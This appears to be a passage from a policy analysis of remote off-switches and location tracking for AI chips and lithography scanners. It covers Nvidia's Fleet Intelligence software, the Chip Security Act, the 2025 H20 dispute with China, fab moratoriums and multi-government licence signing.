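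### What exists and what is only on paper

Companies have built some of the parts an off-switch would need, but there is no public evidence of a working one on any AI chip. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fixed in it at the factory, checks that its firmware is genuine, and can prove its identity to a remote computer. Nvidia designed these features mainly to protect cloud customers from each other, and they don't protect the chip from an owner who is willing to open it.

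Location checks are further along. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs. It has no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). It uses server telemetry and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

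Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. The two lower ratings are "requires R&D", for plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative".

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
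| Location checks in hardware that strongly resists tampering | Requires R&D |
| Renewable licences that use existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Renewable licences that could withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches inside the chip, such as Petrie's | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Joint control of training runs by several parties | Speculative |
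| Monitoring fabs and restricting their equipment | Currently deployable |

Ansari writes that the main objection to remote disablement is "political, not technical". Whoever could withhold the licences, at present mostly the United States, would have power over every country that had bought the chips. Many governments would refuse to accept this, however well the mechanism worked. Ansari contrasts remote disablement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states involved and can't switch off reactors.

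This account of why governments would object is convincing, but it doesn't mean the engineering is nearly finished. Ansari's technical rating for remote disablement is the second lowest of the four. The taxonomy also cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering of computations, and four more years to get it into enough chips. If they had started in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

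The switch to new chips might go faster than that. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip had an off-switch, older chips would account for only a tenth of the total after two years. But Barnett warns that even a small share of untracked chips may be enough for a large secret training run.

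### Fabs as another point of control

Some researchers would rather control chip production than the chips themselves. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. Only a few dozen highly advanced fabs make them, and rival states could check from satellite images and electricity use that a fab had stopped. The three researchers rate the readiness of technology for verifying a fab shutdown as high, and that of hardware-enabled mechanisms as low because these lack even working prototypes. Barnett's 2026 paper adds that governments would find it considerably easier to track new chips than those already sold.

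If computing power grows tenfold in two years, it roughly triples each year, so a moratorium that began a year late would leave about three times as much computing power in the world. The moratorium also wouldn't stop the chips already running.

Remotely disabling scanners would add little to a moratorium that governments had agreed on, because fab owners could switch off the machines themselves and inspectors could check that they had. It might be useful against a country that refused to take part, but only while its fabs stayed connected. It would also stop production of chips for phones and cars, which the same scanners print. Barnett and colleagues mention a more selective option, in which inspectors make sure that a fab produces only authorised designs.

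### Chips and scanners compared

There are far more AI chips than scanners. In July 2025 Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20 chips, which it designed for the Chinese market, from TSMC, according to a Reuters report relayed by DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025). That order is nearly 1,000 times the number of EUV machines in use.

| | AI chips | Scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 300,000 in one order for one model | 314 EUV machines in use worldwide, and about 343 immersion scanners in China |
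| Moving one | One person can carry it | An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, and ASML says customers can't move one without its help |
| Need for the maker's service | Little beyond software updates | Constant for EUV, less for older machines |
| Connection to the maker | Not needed to run, and often absent | Apparently normal for EUV, less certain for older machines |
| One mistaken command to one unit | Lost rent of perhaps $70 a day | About €2.9 million a day for a leading fab |
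| One hostile command to all units | Many AI services could stop at once | Most production of advanced chips could stop |

If each chip rents for $3 an hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a day would cost $7.2 million in lost rent, about as much as stopping two scanners. The harm could be much greater if a hospital or an air traffic system depended on the chips, but the same is true of the chips that a stopped scanner would have printed.

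The most important difference is servicing. An EUV machine would soon stop working without ASML's support, even if it had no off-switch, but a GPU can run for years without help from Nvidia. The American government has almost no control over a GPU once it has been sold, and an off-switch would give the government some. The case for a switch is therefore stronger for chips, even though ASML is probably closer to having one.

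The number of devices also affects how well a lock would hold. Ansari argues that even a state with a specialised laboratory couldn't afford to alter thousands of chips one by one, so an off-switch only has to make tampering slow, expensive and easy for inspectors to detect. This argument doesn't apply to scanners, which are few and valuable enough for China to work on one at a time.

AI chips are much easier to hide than EUV machines, whose locations ASML usually knows. This is why the American debate about chips has mostly been about finding them.

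### Nvidia and the H20

In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track advanced chips sold abroad. The original text also left open the possibility of further measures, including remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. In July, the Trump administration lifted its April ban on selling the H20 chip to China.

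On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the H20 chip's security risks and provide documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and remarks by American AI experts about Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia replied the same day that its chips have no back door that would let anyone access or control them remotely, DW reported. The regulator's suspicion was convenient for a government that wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but American politicians had made it easy to believe by proposing a bill, which had not yet passed.

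A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., went further in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that Nvidia's GPUs have kill switches and arguing that they never should. He argued that because GPUs run in medical scanners and air traffic systems as well as data centres, a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. He did not object to monitoring software that customers choose and control.

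Chinese authorities remained wary after the denial. By 12 August, they had been sending companies notices for several weeks discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably check whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, hardware or simply periodic visits to the data centre. Companies would have to tell the department when a mechanism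 failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when they found signs of tampering.

The department would also have two years to study "enhanced" mechanisms, and up to two more to require any it thought appropriate. If the bill became law in December 2026, chips would need basic checks by December 2027 but might not need the enhanced ones until December 2030. Rehman objects that these deadlines are too long, and that a company could move smuggled chips before an expected inspection. The second objection is a good one, and officials could address it by inspecting at random.

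The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have disagreed in private. Democratic congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that the company's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, but Nvidia's announcement about neoclouds less than three weeks later suggests that Foster was right about the technology.

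As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Like the MATCH Act, it was due to go into the annual defence bill, along with a temporary ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China. The final text was not public. Faisal says the tracking provision requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

The provisions Rehman quotes require companies to verify where chips are and report problems, but not to shut anything down. The difference matters because location evidence is often ambiguous. If a chip in Malaysia responds too slowly, an official can call the data centre or send an inspector, and a mistake does very little harm. Brass and Aarne have described "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. Under that rule, a damaged undersea cable could shut down an honest customer's data centre. The same location check could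 be used for reporting or for shutting chips down, so Chinese officials have some reason to see tracking as a step towards a kill switch.

### Objections to an off-switch

Reber's security objection rests partly on the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. It gave the government a way to read encrypted messages, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The comparison is imperfect because an off-switch doesn't have to let anyone read data. Petrie and colleagues also recommend open-source designs for their guarantee processor, which outsiders could check for flaws. Such checks would help with mistakes in the processor, but the office that issues the licences would still be an attractive target for attackers, as would a toolmaker with an off-switch.

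The H20 affair supports the worry about lost sales, since Chinese buyers came under pressure to avoid a chip because it might have a switch. But China now matters much less to Nvidia. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reports, although it made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. Elsewhere, tracking might increase sales if it made export licences easier to get. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin he worried that new American licensing rules could slow business with honest customers. He would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. But he was talking about location checks, and customers might feel differently about software that could turn off their chips.

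Buyers who distrust American chips could also turn to domestic suppliers. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's own innovation. This is probably a weak argument against an off-switch in China's case, because China is already trying to replace American chips as fast as it can. The argument is stronger for countries such as India or Saudi Arabia, which can buy from Nvidia today and might later pay extra for chips that the US government couldn't disable. An off-switch is useful only while buyers have few alternatives, and they may have more by the time one is ready.

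### Sharing control among several states

Petrie and colleagues partly answer the objection about American control by suggesting that each licence could require signatures from all, or a majority, of an agreed group of governments. Ansari rates joint control of training runs as speculative. No one has built a prototype, and no one has worked out who would belong to the group or what would happen if a member failed to respond.

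The choice between "all" and "a majority" makes a huge difference. If every government has to sign each renewal, any one of them can stop all the chips by refusing, so the arrangement multiplies the number of kill switches. Suppose there are five governments, and each independently fails to sign 2% of the time, whether through a dispute or a technical fault. The chance that a renewal fails is then

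$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

If three of five signatures are enough, a renewal fails only when at least three governments don't sign, which happens in about one in 13,000 renewals. Stopping the chips deliberately would then take at least three governments acting together. In a real dispute, allies would probably refuse together, so the true risk would be higher.

A majority rule might make an off-switch acceptable to countries that would never trust the United States alone, but the United States could then no longer stop a smuggled chip by itself. It might agree to that in a treaty to halt dangerous AI development, where it would want the same assurance about China's chips. It has much less reason to agree when enforcing its own export rules.

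Shared control would be harder to use for scanners in Taiwan. Governments could discuss a chip licence for weeks before it was due, but they might have to order TSMC's machines to stop within hours of an invasion. Authorisations that expire unless renewed would avoid the need for a rushed order. If each renewal needed signatures from both the Taiwanese and Dutch governments, an invader who captured Taiwan's government still couldn't keep the scanners running. But the Dutch government could also stop TSMC's machines in peacetime by refusing to sign, which TSMC would be unlikely to accept.
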